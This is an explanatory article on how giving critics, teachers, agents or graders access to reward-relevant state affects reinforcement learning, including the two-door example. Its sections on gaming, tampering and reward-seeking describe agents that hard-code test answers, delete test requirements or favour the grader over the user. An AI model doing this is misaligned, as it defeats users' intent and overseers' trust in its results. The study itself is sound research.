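# Effects of giving agents privileged access to reward-relevant state

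## What is reward-relevant state, and who can be allowed to see it?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program, the agent, to choose actions that earn a high numerical score, the reward. The reward may come from code that checks where a box has come to rest in a robot simulator, or from a suite of tests run on software that a language model has tried to repair. Reward-relevant state is the information used to compute the reward, such as positions, sensor readings, tests, reference answers, and grading criteria. The training's designer decides which parts of the system receive this information. For example, the designer can hide a test file from the agent, show it to the agent, or show it only to another program that helps with the training.

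### The agent, its observations and its reward

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes the standard setup. At each time step $t$, the agent receives a description of its environment's state, $S_t$, and selects an action, $A_t$. One step later, it receives a reward, $R_{t+1}$, and a new state, $S_{t+1}$. In one example, a robot arm picks up objects and places them elsewhere. Its actions are motor voltages, and its states are the latest joint angles and velocities. It earns +1 for each object it places, minus a small penalty for jerky movement. Joint angles alone do not determine whether an object is in the right place, so whatever awards the +1 needs another source of information, such as a camera.

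The agent's aim is reward over the long run. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the return from time $t$ as

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17, so the agent has a reason to hurry. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there onwards. An effective agent goes by value and not just by the next reward, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains.

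Real agents often cannot observe the whole state, a condition called partial observability, although simple treatments assume they can. In Murphy's example, an agent in a maze sees only what is in front of it, and a view of a door may fit many places, each requiring a different move. The agent then has to rely on its history, $h_t = (o_0, a_0, \dots, o_t)$, the record of what it has observed and done so far. In principle, it could use that record to compute a probability for every possible hidden state and act on those probabilities. Murphy calls the exact calculation "wildly intractable", and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists what agents may need instead: memory, recurrent networks, estimated beliefs, or policies that take the history as input.

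*Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2026) writes the policy, which chooses actions, as $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$ and the reward as $R(s_t, a_t)$. The reward depends on the true state $s_t$, but the policy has only the history $h_t$. Privileged access gives some part of the system information about $s_t$ that the history doesn't provide.

Many training methods add a second learned component, the critic. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) describes the division of labour: the actor (another name for the policy) selects actions, and the critic estimates what they are worth. After each step the training program compares the outcome with the critic's estimate $V$:

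$$\hat{A}_t = r_t + \gamma V(h_{t+1}) - V(h_t)$$

A positive result means the action turned out better than the critic predicted. Training makes actions with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely. The critic isn't used to choose actions, so the designer can discard it when training ends.

### Where the reward comes from

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes the system that produces reward as an implemented reward function, typically a computer program, plus a mechanism that collects sensory data for it and sometimes a channel through which the user can update the reward function. In the paper's running example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid, and the reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. The reward function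 may see only part of the grid, and its view may differ from the agent's. Reward-relevant state therefore includes the true position of the diamonds, the image that reaches the reward function, and the rule that a diamond counts +1, and an agent could have access to any one of these without the others.

Coding agents have an equivalent. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) builds training tasks from old GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to a piece of software. The pipeline splits each merged change into the fix and its tests, restores the code to its state before the fix, and produces a script that runs the tests. The script must fail on the broken code and pass on the repaired code. The agent's reward is then whether the script passes, so the tests determine the reward directly. The original fix isn't a direct part of the reward, but it is a complete solution that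 an agent can copy if it finds it.

The grader is the program, model or person whose judgment sets the reward. It can be a test script. Tests cannot check the layout or appearance of web pages, so the Qwen Team grades those using a language model with a checklist that averages 25.9 items per task. The checklist is also part of the reward-relevant state.

### Four recipients

To "see" reward-relevant state, for a program, is to receive it as input. Four parts of a training set-up can do so.

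| Recipient | Use | Robotics | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The critic | Better estimates of future reward | The critic receives exact object positions from the simulator; the policy receives camera images | The critic receives the hidden tests and rates a half-finished program; the model writing it receives only the bug report |
| A teacher | Good actions for a student to copy | The teacher knows how slippery the ground is; the student learns the same gait from joint sensors | A copy of the model that has read the reference solution guides a copy that has not |
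| The agent itself | Choice of actions | A can-collecting robot reads its own battery level | The test file sits in the agent's working directory |
| Only the grader | Computing the reward | An overhead camera scores each grasp and feeds nothing else | Hidden tests run after the agent submits its work |

In Sutton and Barto's example, a can-collecting robot receives a reward of 1 for each can and loses 3 if its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. Its reward therefore depends partly on the battery's charge level, which it can read. Using that reading is legitimate, and the robot would do its job worse without it.

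Privileged information is information that some part of the system has during training but the deployed agent lacks. Examples from Ebi and colleagues include extra camera views, simulator states, expert policies and outside knowledge drawn from large pretrained models. When the critic receives more information than the policy, the method is called an asymmetric actor-critic.

Keeping information for the grader alone is hard. The agent learns a little about the tests from every score, and over many attempts this adds up. Information also leaks in other ways. A software repository, for example, stores its own history, and if that history runs past the date of the task, it includes the fix. The Qwen Team therefore deletes the later commits, and it also cuts off network access wherever the task doesn't need it. An experiment on visibility has to establish both what the designer intends the agent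 to see and what the agent can actually find, since the two can differ.

### Reading, writing, and when

Read access is the ability to see reward-relevant state, and write access is the ability to change it. Sutton and Barto draw the border of the agent with this difference in mind. They place the computation of the reward outside the agent because it defines the task, so the agent must not be able to change it at will. The agent may know how its reward is computed and still find the task hard, just as a person may know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still fail to solve it. The border marks the limit of the agent's control, "not of its knowledge". On this account read access is harmless by definition, an assumption that later evidence has to test.

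In practice, every useful agent has write access to something its reward depends on. For example, a robot that could not move the diamonds could not do its job. Problems arise when the agent can also change the readings used to compute its reward, or the rule that computes it. In one of Everitt and colleagues' grids, the agent can add fake diamonds to its own observations, which they compare to taping small pictures over part of a camera lens. A coding agent that can overwrite the test file is in a similar position.

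Read access to reward-relevant state does not imply write access, or vice versa. An engineer can make a test file readable but lock it against changes. An agent that never sees the hidden tests may still be able to edit the configuration file that sets which tests run and their time limits, and a robot may be able to knock a camera whose images it never receives. Telling an agent not to change a file, unlike locking the file, leaves it able to do so. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), a coding agent is told to write a function in one file and leave the test file alone, but it has the tools to edit both.

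Access can also change when training ends. The critic and the teacher are no longer used, so any information that only they receive is privileged. The agent's own inputs may or may not remain available. A warehouse robot reads its battery gauge both in the simulator and on the warehouse floor, but the exact coordinates of every box exist only in the simulator. A coding agent may find tests in both its training tasks and a customer's project, but a reference solution exists only for bugs that have already been fixed. Write access can change too. A simulated robot may be able to move the virtual camera used to score it, while the real camera is bolted to the ceiling. A company may let an agent edit anything in a training sandbox but lock the test folder in the product. Graders can remain in use after training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al.,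 2026) uses "grader" for the reward model in training, the scorer of an evaluation, and the monitor that watches a deployed model.

### Gaming, tampering and reward-seeking

Specification gaming, which many sources call reward hacking, means scoring highly on the reward as written without doing the intended task. In a well-known case, an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to circle endlessly and crash into targets for points instead of finishing the race.

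Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal condition. Let $J_{\text{true}}$ be the expected return under the reward the designers want and $J_{\text{proxy}}$ the expected return under the reward they wrote. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

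Suppose a householder values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each, but the cleaning robot's written reward counts only the attic. If the robot stops cleaning the bedroom and kitchen and cleans the attic instead, its written score rises from 0 to 1 while the true score falls from 2 to 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that, across all policies, including partly random ones, two rewards can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. This standard is strict, because one bad pair of policies makes the rewards hackable even if training would never find it. Still, it follows that an imperfect reward is usually enough to make gaming possible. What the agent can see affects which policies it can carry out and how easily it finds the bad ones.

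Reward tampering is when an agent earns reward by changing the process that computes it or the inputs to that process. Everitt and colleagues treat the two as separate problems. In one version of their grid, the values of rocks and diamonds are stored on floor tiles, and the agent can flip each value between −1 and +1 by stepping on its tile. An agent that simply maximizes reward does best by setting both values to +1 and collecting everything. For changed inputs, they imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to have arrived, and stops driving.

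The line between gaming and tampering is not perfectly sharp. Skalse and colleagues regard tampering as a special case of reward hacking and call the distinction "somewhat imprecise", because a reward function could in principle penalize tampering if the state recorded its effects. A rough way to separate most cases is to restore the original tests, sensors and scoring code and score the result again, which removes reward gained by tampering but not reward gained by gaming. Changes to sensor readings are harder to classify, since a robot changes what its camera shows whenever it turns its head. Everitt and colleagues count a change as tampering only when it goes beyond the range the designers intended.

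Reward-seeking concerns why an agent acts as it does. A reward-seeking agent does what it believes the grader rewards, even when users or developers want something else. Under Højmark and colleagues' definition, the model must represent its grader in some way and let beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour. The boat is not a reward-seeker, because getting high reward is not enough. A reward-seeker may behave impeccably as long as it believes the grader rewards good behaviour. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as wanting high reward on the current episode, while Højmark and colleagues also include models that seek the approval of evaluators and monitors outside training.

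The coding task with the two files shows how gaming, tampering and reward-seeking differ. Some of its test files contradict themselves, so no honest function can pass. For example, the tests might require that an input of 3 return 9 and, a few lines later, that it return 10. An agent that writes a function to count its own calls, returning 9 the first time and 10 the second, is gaming, because it passes the tests without changing them. An agent that deletes the second requirement from the test file is tampering. Reward-seeking may leave no such evidence. Suppose the tests are sound and the user has asked for plain loops, but the agent writes a more compact construction because it believes the grader rewards that style. The code is correct and passes every test, but the agent has still put the grader ahead of the user. Reward-seeking can also lead to gaming or tampering if the agent believes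 that the grader checks only whether the tests pass.

Published figures often combine different kinds of reward hacking. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* uses a language model to label an edit as a hack if it either treats test inputs specially or changes the tests. The Qwen Team lists overfitting to visible tests, tampering with tests, and shaping patches around expectations about the grader as separate behaviours, but counts them all as reward hacking. Readers cannot tell from a single hacking rate which of these behaviours changed when an agent became able or unable to see the tests.

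### The two-door task

A small task lets us calculate the effects of each arrangement. A prize worth +1 is equally likely to be behind either of two doors, and opening the wrong door gives a reward of −1. A sign shows which door is right, but reading it gives a reward of −0.1. The agent can open a door immediately or read the sign first, and the episode ends when it opens a door. The reward-relevant state is the location of the prize, which a designer can give to the critic, a teacher or the agent, or keep for the grader.

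Letting an agent or its trainers see a reward-relevant fact, such as a prize behind a door, a sensor reading or a test file, raises three questions: whether this access makes the agent more or less likely to game its reward, whether it makes the agent more or less likely to tamper with that reward, and what the agent does when the information is withdrawn.

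## What happens when only the critic sees it?

In an asymmetric actor-critic, the critic sees more than the policy. If the extra information includes reward-relevant state, it can make training on a flawed reward more efficient, so this setup isn't necessarily safe even though the agent itself gets nothing new to exploit.

### How the critic's information reaches the policy

Training repeats a short cycle. The policy acts on its history alone, while the training program records everything, including the hidden state. The critic then uses its privileged input to predict the return from each recorded moment. The program compares these predictions with what actually happened, which gives the advantage $\hat{A}_t$ of each action, and it adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

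$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \hat{A}_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\right]$$

The last factor is the change in parameters that makes action $a_t$ more likely after history $h_t$. The advantage is a single number that sets the size and sign of that change, and the privileged information affects the update only through this number. The critic is not part of $\pi_\theta$, so deleting it after training does not change how the agent acts.

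The same scheme works for language models. The history is the prompt plus the text so far, each action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the reward usually arrives once, at the end. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) trains a model to solve Sudoku puzzles while its critic sees the completed grid. This critic can judge whether a partly filled grid can still be finished by comparing it with the solution, whereas an ordinary critic would have to solve much of the puzzle itself.

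Lerrel Pinto and colleagues introduced the method in 2017 for robots that learn from images. They trained in simulation, giving the policy images and the critic the simulator's compact state. According to Baisero and Amato's *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2022), each image showed almost the entire workspace. The policy was therefore missing very little, and the main benefit was that the critic did not have to learn to interpret images. Problems appear when the agent has to act to get information it lacks.

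### Why the critic also needs the history

The two-door task shows what can go wrong. Suppose there is no discounting and the policy reads the sign with probability $p$ and guesses otherwise, always obeying the sign when it reads it. Reading first earns 0.9, while guessing earns 0 on average.

Now give the critic the location of the prize and nothing else. The prize stays where it is when the agent reads the sign, so this critic, $V(s)$, must assign the same value before and after the reading. If $p = 0.05$, about one episode in 20 includes a reading. That episode contributes a return of 0.9 from the start and a return of 1 from the moment after the reading, while the other 19 average 0. A critic fitted to average returns therefore settles at $1.9/21$, or about 0.09. In general,

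$$V(s) = \frac{0.9p + p}{1+p} = \frac{1.9p}{1+p}$$

The one-step advantage is the immediate reward plus the change in the critic's estimate. Reading the sign does not change this critic's estimate, so the advantage of reading is just the −0.1 penalty. Guessing earns an average reward of 0 and ends the episode, so its advantage is $-V(s)$. Guessing therefore has the higher advantage when $V(s) = 1.9p/(1+p)$ is less than 0.1, which happens when $p$ is below 1/18. An agent that starts by reading less often than this will learn to stop reading entirely.

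A critic $V(h,s)$ that receives both the history and the state assigns different values to the two moments, $0.9p$ at the start and 1 after reading. The advantage is $-0.1 + 1 - 0.9p$ for reading and $-0.9p$ for guessing, so reading's advantage is higher by 0.9 for every $p$. The two critics compare as follows when $p = 0.05$.

| Critic | Advantage of reading | Advantage of guessing | Difference |
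|---|---|---|---|
| $V(s)$ | −0.100 | −0.090 | −0.010 |
| $V(h,s)$ | 0.855 | −0.045 | 0.900 |

The threshold is only 1/18 because reading the sign carries a small penalty. If the penalty were 0.5, the state-only critic would favour guessing for every $p$ below 1/2. If it were 2/3, the critic would favour guessing for every $p$ below 1, even though reading would still be worth 1/3 more than guessing.

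The error arises because $V(s)$ stands in for the rest of the episode. If the program waits for the full return and then subtracts $V(s)$, reading scores $0.9 - V(s)$, guessing scores $-V(s)$, and the gap is 0.9 again. Many algorithms blend the two approaches using a setting $\lambda$, where 0 gives the one-step estimate and 1 gives the full return. In the two-door task, any $\lambda$ above 0.1 makes reading look better than guessing. If many steps separated the sign from the doors, $\lambda$ would have to be closer to 1.

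Baisero and Amato prove the general result. Two histories can leave the agent equally uncertain about the state and still lead it to act differently, and so to earn different returns. An estimate based on the state alone has the same average after both histories, so it must be wrong for at least one of them. There is also a more basic difficulty. The return from a state depends on what the agent remembers, and histories of many different lengths can lead to the same state. In general, $V(s)$ therefore has no fixed value for the critic to converge on, and its target can keep shifting throughout training. Adding the history solves both problems, because the history determines what the agent will do and the state determines how the environment will respond. Averaged over the states that are possible given the history, the combined critic gives exactly the value the policy gradient requires:

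$$V(h) = \mathbb{E}_{s \mid h}\left[V(h,s)\right]$$

The state-only critic is unbiased in one special case, where each observation corresponds to exactly one state and the policy acts only on the latest observation. Pinto and colleagues' robot tasks came close to this, which may explain why the bias did not hurt their results.

Baisero and Amato then compared the critics on eight navigation tasks, with 20 runs for each setting. Two of the tasks, both named Heaven-Hell, are larger versions of the two doors in which the agent must visit a priest to learn which side of a fork leads to heaven. Only agents trained with the critic that had both inputs learned to solve them. Agents trained with the state-only critic failed completely on four of the eight tasks and were competitive on just one. At the fork in Heaven-Hell, the state-only critic gave the same value whether or not the agent had visited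 the priest, so it could not credit the visit.

### What the extra information buys

In principle, a critic that sees only the history also provides a correct gradient. In the two-door task, such a critic would learn the values $0.9p$ and 1 and recover the full gap of 0.9 without access to the prize's location. Privileged information is therefore an advantage only if it makes learning faster or more reliable.

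The gains can be large. *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* (2026) tests control policies on thruster failures that they cannot observe directly. In one setting, a policy with no memory scored 4.8% without a privileged critic and 66.4% when the critic received the true fault state. Adding memory to the policy raised the latter score to about 70%, but the best policy with memory and no privileged critic scored only 4.0%. The memoryless policy cannot use past movements to work out what has failed, so it presumably learned behaviour that copes with many different failures.

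Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025), in *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*, identify one source of such gains. Practical agents compress their history into a limited memory, such as the last few observations, and this can cause aliasing, where one memory stands for histories with different implications. Suppose an agent that remembers only its latest observation reads a sign and then walks down a blank corridor. Its full history identifies the correct door with certainty, but its memory leaves the odds at 50–50. For a critic that sees only the memory, the bound on the error contains the term

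$$\varepsilon_{\text{alias}} = \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\Big\| \mathbb{E}\big[ D_0 + \gamma^{m} D_m + \gamma^{2m} D_{2m} + \dots \,\big|\, Z_0 \big] \Big\|$$

$D_t$ is the distance, at step $t$, between the state probabilities implied by the full history and those implied by the memory $Z_t$. This distance is 0.5 in the corridor. $m$ is the number of steps of real reward the critic uses before it switches to its own estimate, and the outer bars denote an average over the situations the agent visits. When the critic also receives the state, the whole term disappears, as does a related error term in the bound on the policy's performance.

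This analysis suggests that a privileged critic should help most when the agent's memory is poor, but it does not guarantee that the critic will do better. The analysis assumes linear function approximation and a fixed rule for updating the memory, whereas most modern agents learn what to remember. Another error term can grow, because the policy has to fit advantages that depend on a state it cannot observe. The analysis also compares upper bounds on error, and actual errors may be well below them.

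*Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines how many episodes training needs when observations are noisy but still carry a minimum amount of information about the state. Even with an unbiased critic, the plain algorithm can need a number of episodes that grows faster than any power of the problem's size. This is because finding a near-optimal policy in these problems takes a great deal of computation, under standard assumptions, and the plain algorithm does only a little computation per episode.

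Their alternative uses the hidden states to learn an approximate belief, $b(z)$, which is a probability for each state given a short memory $z$. It then updates the policy for every possible memory, including those that no recent episode has visited:

$$\pi^{\text{new}}(a \mid z) \propto \pi^{\text{old}}(a \mid z)\, \exp\left(\eta\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(z)}\left[Q(z,s,a)\right]\right)$$

$Q(z,s,a)$ is the critic's estimate of the return after action $a$, and $\eta$ sets the size of the update. The number of episodes needed then grows only polynomially, although computing time grows somewhat faster. The new method beat the plain algorithm in seven of eight small test problems, each with two or three states. In one of them it earned 7.10 against the plain algorithm's 6.41, though the spread across runs was wide. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that scaling the method to large deep-learning tasks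 would take considerable engineering.

### Choosing what to show the critic

Simulators often provide far more information than a critic can use. Ebi and colleagues prove that the critic can receive any signal generated from the state, instead of the full state, without biasing the policy gradient, provided it also receives the history. The designer can therefore choose signals by how much they help.

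They propose two tests. The first can run before training, on episodes collected by an agent acting at random. It predicts both the return and the candidate signal from the history and action, then checks whether the prediction errors vary together. If they do, the signal contains information about future reward that the history lacks. The second test trains one critic with the signal and one without it, and compares how well they predict returns.

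In a synthetic task, each state had five features, and the reward depended almost entirely on the fourth and fifth. The policy saw only the first two. Total return over training averaged 106,000 with an ordinary critic, 119,000 when the critic saw all five features, and 123,000 when it saw all but the irrelevant third. The standard deviations over ten runs were about 16,000 to 18,000, so the difference between the two privileged critics could easily be chance. The gain over the ordinary critic is more convincing, and it came from the two features that determine the reward. Showing the critic only one of those two raised the total to at most 111,000. On this evidence, reward-relevant state is the most useful information to give a critic.

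Some information must still be kept from the critic. Venkatraman and colleagues show that when the critic's prediction serves only as a baseline, the gradient is unbiased if the extra information is independent, given the history, of the action the critic is helping to evaluate. A reference solution meets this condition because it existed before the model wrote anything. The test result for the model's finished program does not, and a critic given that result could predict the reward perfectly, so every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing. The critic may see other attempts at the same problem along with their scores. In a code-reasoning task, a critic with this information outperformed both an ordinary critic and a common method that uses no critic.

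Privileged information can also go into a world model, a learned simulator in which the agent practises. The Informed Dreamer algorithm trains its world model to predict privileged information, but its encoder, which processes each new observation, never receives that information. *Reinformed Dreamer* (Lambrechts, Bolland and colleagues, 2026) adds a second encoder that does receive it, and uses it to guide the ordinary encoder that the agent keeps at deployment. The new version matched or beat both Informed Dreamer and the original Dreamer in all but four of the environments tested, but took about 20% longer to train. The privileged information shapes the agent's internal representation of its observations, so it influences the policy more directly than a critic's advantages do.

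### Why does the state help at all?

The policy gradient needs only $V(h)$, the value given the history, and the true state adds nothing to that value. Baisero and Amato argue that, in theory, a state drawn at random from those the history allows would work just as well as the real one. They suggest that the state can still help the critic by summarizing the history. A critic given a long record of observations has to learn which few events mattered, and the state often reflects those events directly.

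Baisero's *Role of State in Partially Observable RL* lists possible explanations for why giving the critic the state might help. The state might supply information that the history lacks, or restate what the history already contains. It might add useful randomness to the policy's updates, which would encourage exploration. Or it might be easier to learn from than the history, so that the critic improves early, which improves the policy, and the better policy collects better data. One proposed experiment replaces the true state with another that is consistent with the history. If learning is just as fast, the benefit cannot depend on the critic seeing the true state. Another tests the exploration explanation by adding random noise of matching size to an ordinary critic's values.

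The language-model results suggest that a privileged critic also reduces noise in training. Venkatraman and colleagues use full returns ($\lambda = 1$), so the critic can only make each step less erratic, without changing the average direction of training. The privileged critic still gave the highest training reward in all four of their experiments, with the largest gain on Sudoku. They used a 4-billion-parameter model and only two or three runs per setting, so the sizes of the gains are uncertain.

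### Does a better-informed critic lead to more gaming?

A policy trained this way cannot look up the inputs to its reward when it acts. Suppose a coding agent's critic reads the hidden tests during training. When the agent later meets a new bug with new hidden tests, it knows only what it can infer about them from the bug report and the code. It cannot copy an expected output it has never seen, which rules out the most direct way to game a test.

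Facts about the training tasks can still end up in the policy's parameters. The closest evidence is from *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026), which gave a critic the reference answers to mathematics problems. One experiment used only 1,460 problems and ran for 1,500 rounds of 1,024 attempts, roughly a thousand attempts per problem. With the privileged critic, the training reward rose faster. Accuracy on a separate competition, AIME 2025, also rose faster at first, but it peaked and began to fall sooner. With about 40,300 problems, the privileged critic improved both training speed and competition accuracy.

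The decline on the small set is overfitting, which differs from gaming because the rewards were still accurate. But it shows that a better-informed critic can keep raising the training score while the ability the designers care about gets worse. The larger experiment suggests that training on a wide range of fresh problems protects against this.

An unbiased critic does not protect against a flawed reward, because it leaves the average direction of training unchanged, and that direction is towards a higher reward as written. Suppose the sensor behind the left door is faulty and always reports a prize. Opening the left door immediately then earns a written reward of 1, while reading the sign and obeying it earns 0.9. The true values are 0 and 0.9. Even with a perfectly accurate $V(h,s)$ critic, the agent would learn to open the left door every time. If privileged information makes the critic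 more accurate, the agent should learn to do this in fewer episodes.

Giving the same information to the grader can correct the reward itself, which a critic that only predicts reward cannot do. In *Toward Interactive Understanding of Code APIs* (2026), a language-model agent sends inputs to an unfamiliar function to work out what it does. The paper's "critic" assigns the rewards, so it is a grader in the sense used here. The agent improved substantially when this grader had access to the true function, but training without that access left the agent worse than before, because the grader had nothing to check the agent's guesses against.

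A brief search of the literature found no experiment that measures gaming with and without a privileged critic. One test by Qi and colleagues comes close to the conditions needed. In it, a language model judge scores open-ended answers against a rubric that the critic also sees. Giving the critic the rubric improved its predictions but not the scores. Because the scores come from the judge, they can't show whether the answers were good or the trained model had only learned to produce answers the judge scores highly.

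A direct experiment would train two copies of a coding agent on the same incomplete tests, let only one agent's critic read those tests, and then score both agents on a complete set. Comparing the agents after equal amounts of training would show whether the privileged critic leads to gaming sooner. Comparing them at the same score on the incomplete tests would show whether it makes gaming more common for a given level of apparent success or only speeds up training.

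## What happens when a teacher sees it and a student copies the teacher?

A teacher influences the policy more directly than a critic does, because it gives the student actions to copy. The designer first trains a teacher with access to reward-relevant state, then trains a student to imitate it using only the inputs the deployed agent will have. In robotics, this is often faster than reinforcement learning from raw sensor data. It works badly when the teacher's choices depend on facts the student cannot infer from its inputs. The student may also copy any exploits the teacher has learned.

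### Learning to act, then learning to see

In *Learning by Cheating* (2019), Chen, Zhou and colleagues trained two agents in a driving simulator, a teacher and a student that copied it. The teacher received a map of the scene from above, showing lanes, traffic lights, vehicles and pedestrians, and learned to drive by copying a hand-written autopilot. The student received the image from one forward-facing camera, the car's speed and a command such as "turn left". The teacher could therefore learn to drive without having to interpret camera images, which the student learned to do while copying a competent driver.

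Recordings of a good driver contain few mistakes, so a student trained only on them doesn't learn how to recover. One small steering error takes it somewhere the recordings don't cover, where it is likely to make a larger one. DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, collects labels in the places the student actually reaches:

1. The student acts, and the training program records each state it reaches.
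2. The teacher supplies the action it would have taken in each of those states.
3. The program adds these examples to its dataset, retrains the student on all of them, and starts again.

In an unfamiliar town and weather, a student that copied the autopilot directly completed 20% of routes, and one that copied the privileged teacher on the same recordings completed 16%. Adding DAgger raised the second figure to 64%. When the teacher also labelled each moment with what it would do under every possible command, the student completed 96% of routes without DAgger and 100% with it. The gains came from being able to query the teacher for any state and any command, since its better view did not help by itself.

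Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, used the same two stages for a four-legged robot that walks without cameras. Their teacher learned by reinforcement learning in a simulator, which gave it the height of the ground around each foot, the friction and the contact forces. The student had only a recent history of readings from the robot's joints and motion sensors. Its training minimized

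$$\mathcal{L} = (\bar{a}_t - a_t)^2 + (\bar{l}_t - l_t)^2$$

where $\bar{a}_t$ and $a_t$ are the teacher's and student's actions, and $\bar{l}_t$ and $l_t$ are their internal summaries of the terrain. The second term trains the student to infer the ground from the way its legs have been moving. When a foot caught on a step 16.8 cm high, for example, the trained robot lifted it higher on the next swing. Direct reinforcement learning on the student's inputs had failed to produce a walking robot in a reasonable time.

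The recipe is still in use. *MARCH* (2026) applies it to humanoids crossing sparse footholds, and *PTLD* (2026) to robot hands with touch sensors.

### The imitation gap in the two-door task

Lee and colleagues' student could recover much of what its teacher saw, because slippery or uneven ground affects how a leg moves. In the two-door task, only the sign reveals where the prize is. A teacher that is given the prize's location has no reason to give up 0.1 reward to read the sign, so it opens the correct door immediately and earns 1.

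Every episode looks the same to the student at the start. The teacher opens the left door in half of them and the right door in the other half, so the student learns to open each door half the time. This earns 0 on average, while the best policy without privileged information reads the sign and earns 0.9. Only 0.1 of the one-point gap between teacher and student is unavoidable for an agent that isn't told where the prize is. The student loses the other 0.9 because it copied a teacher that never needed to read the sign.

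DAgger does not help here. If an untrained student happens to read the sign, the teacher labels the next step with the correct door, so the student can learn to obey the sign. But the teacher always labels the first step with a door, which trains the student not to read the sign.

In general, a student can at best match the teacher's action averaged over what the student cannot see. If training minimizes the usual measure of mismatch between the two sets of action probabilities, the KL divergence from teacher to student, the best student is

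$$\pi_S(a \mid h) = \sum_s P(s \mid h)\, \pi_T(a \mid s)$$

where $P(s \mid h)$ is the probability of state $s$ given the student's history $h$. With steering angles and a squared-error loss, the student learns the average angle. A teacher that passes a tree on the left in half of all cases and on the right in the other half, for reasons hidden from the student, trains it to drive into the tree.

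The gap can appear even when the student has no way to find out what the teacher knows. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (Li, Xie and Lu, 2025) describes a version with no sign, in which the reward is 2 for a correct left door, 1 for a correct right door and 0 for a wrong door. A student that copies the teacher opens each door half the time and gets an average reward of 0.75, while always opening the left door would average 1. The teacher's actions show which door is correct in each episode but not how much each door is worth, which the student needs to know to choose well under uncertainty.

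### When copying beats reinforcement learning

Most robots fall somewhere between these cases, with sensors that usually reveal the state but sometimes mislead. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, model this with what they call a perturbed Block MDP. In state $s$, the agent receives observation $x$ with probability

$$O(x \mid s) = (1-\delta)\,\tilde{O}(x \mid s) + \delta\, E(x \mid s)$$

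The first part, $\tilde{O}$, gives an observation that identifies the state exactly. With probability $\delta$, the observation comes from $E$ instead and can be anything, including one that normally belongs to another state.

Copying and reinforcement learning depend on different properties of such a task. Copying requires the student to know which state it is in, since the teacher's action depends on it. Song and colleagues measure the student's remaining doubt at step $t$ by the decodability error,

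$$\mathbb{E}\left[1 - \max_s b_t(s)\right]$$

where $b_t(s)$ is the probability of state $s$ given the full history. If the history leaves a 90% chance of one state, the error is 0.1. Reinforcement learning on the student's inputs can work even when this doubt is large. It mainly requires that the last few observations contain nearly as much information about the state as the whole history does.

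If the environment has no randomness of its own, evidence accumulates. A robot that knows where it was and what it did can work out where it is, and can discount a misleading reading. For small $\delta$ the decodability error then shrinks exponentially over time. Song and colleagues prove that a student copying the best teacher through a variant of DAgger loses at most

$$\mathcal{O}(\delta) + 2H\sqrt{S}\,(8\delta)^{L/2}$$

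in total reward, where $H$ is the number of steps, $S$ the number of states and $L$ the number of recent observations the student uses. The first term comes mainly from the early steps, before the student has located itself. The second vanishes as $L$ grows, provided $\delta$ is below 1/8.

Random dynamics make the student uncertain about the state again at every step. In the extreme case, the state is reshuffled each time, so past observations are useless and a longer memory doesn't help. If 5% of readings mislead the student, its chance of matching the teacher for 20 steps in a row is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. The same task is easy with reinforcement learning, because each step is a separate small problem and the agent only has to learn the most rewarding response to each reading.

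The experiments used three simulated bodies (a walker, a dog and a humanoid), with five runs per setting. The teachers received the simulator's state, while the students received a short stack of recent observations. Without added randomness, DAgger achieved the best final performance on all three bodies and converged faster than reinforcement learning, even counting the time spent training the teacher. Copying from fixed recordings performed comparably on the walker but worse on the other two.

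Song and colleagues then added random errors (motor noise) to every action of the dog and the humanoid. As the noise increased, reinforcement learning generally gained on DAgger and overtook it at the higher levels. Giving the student more frames did not improve DAgger, but it sometimes improved reinforcement learning, though training took longer. These results agree with the theory, but one check did not. The dog had the largest estimated loss of information from using only recent frames, yet reinforcement learning came closest to the best achievable score on the dog.

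In the same experiments, Song and colleagues trained teachers at five levels of motor noise, from 0.1 to 0.5, then had students copy each one in an environment with noise of 0.2. Some teachers trained with more noise produced better students than the teacher trained at 0.2, by a large margin for the humanoid and a small one for the dog.

Their explanation is that confusing two states does no harm if the teacher acts the same way in both. The more relevant error is therefore uncertainty about the teacher's action,

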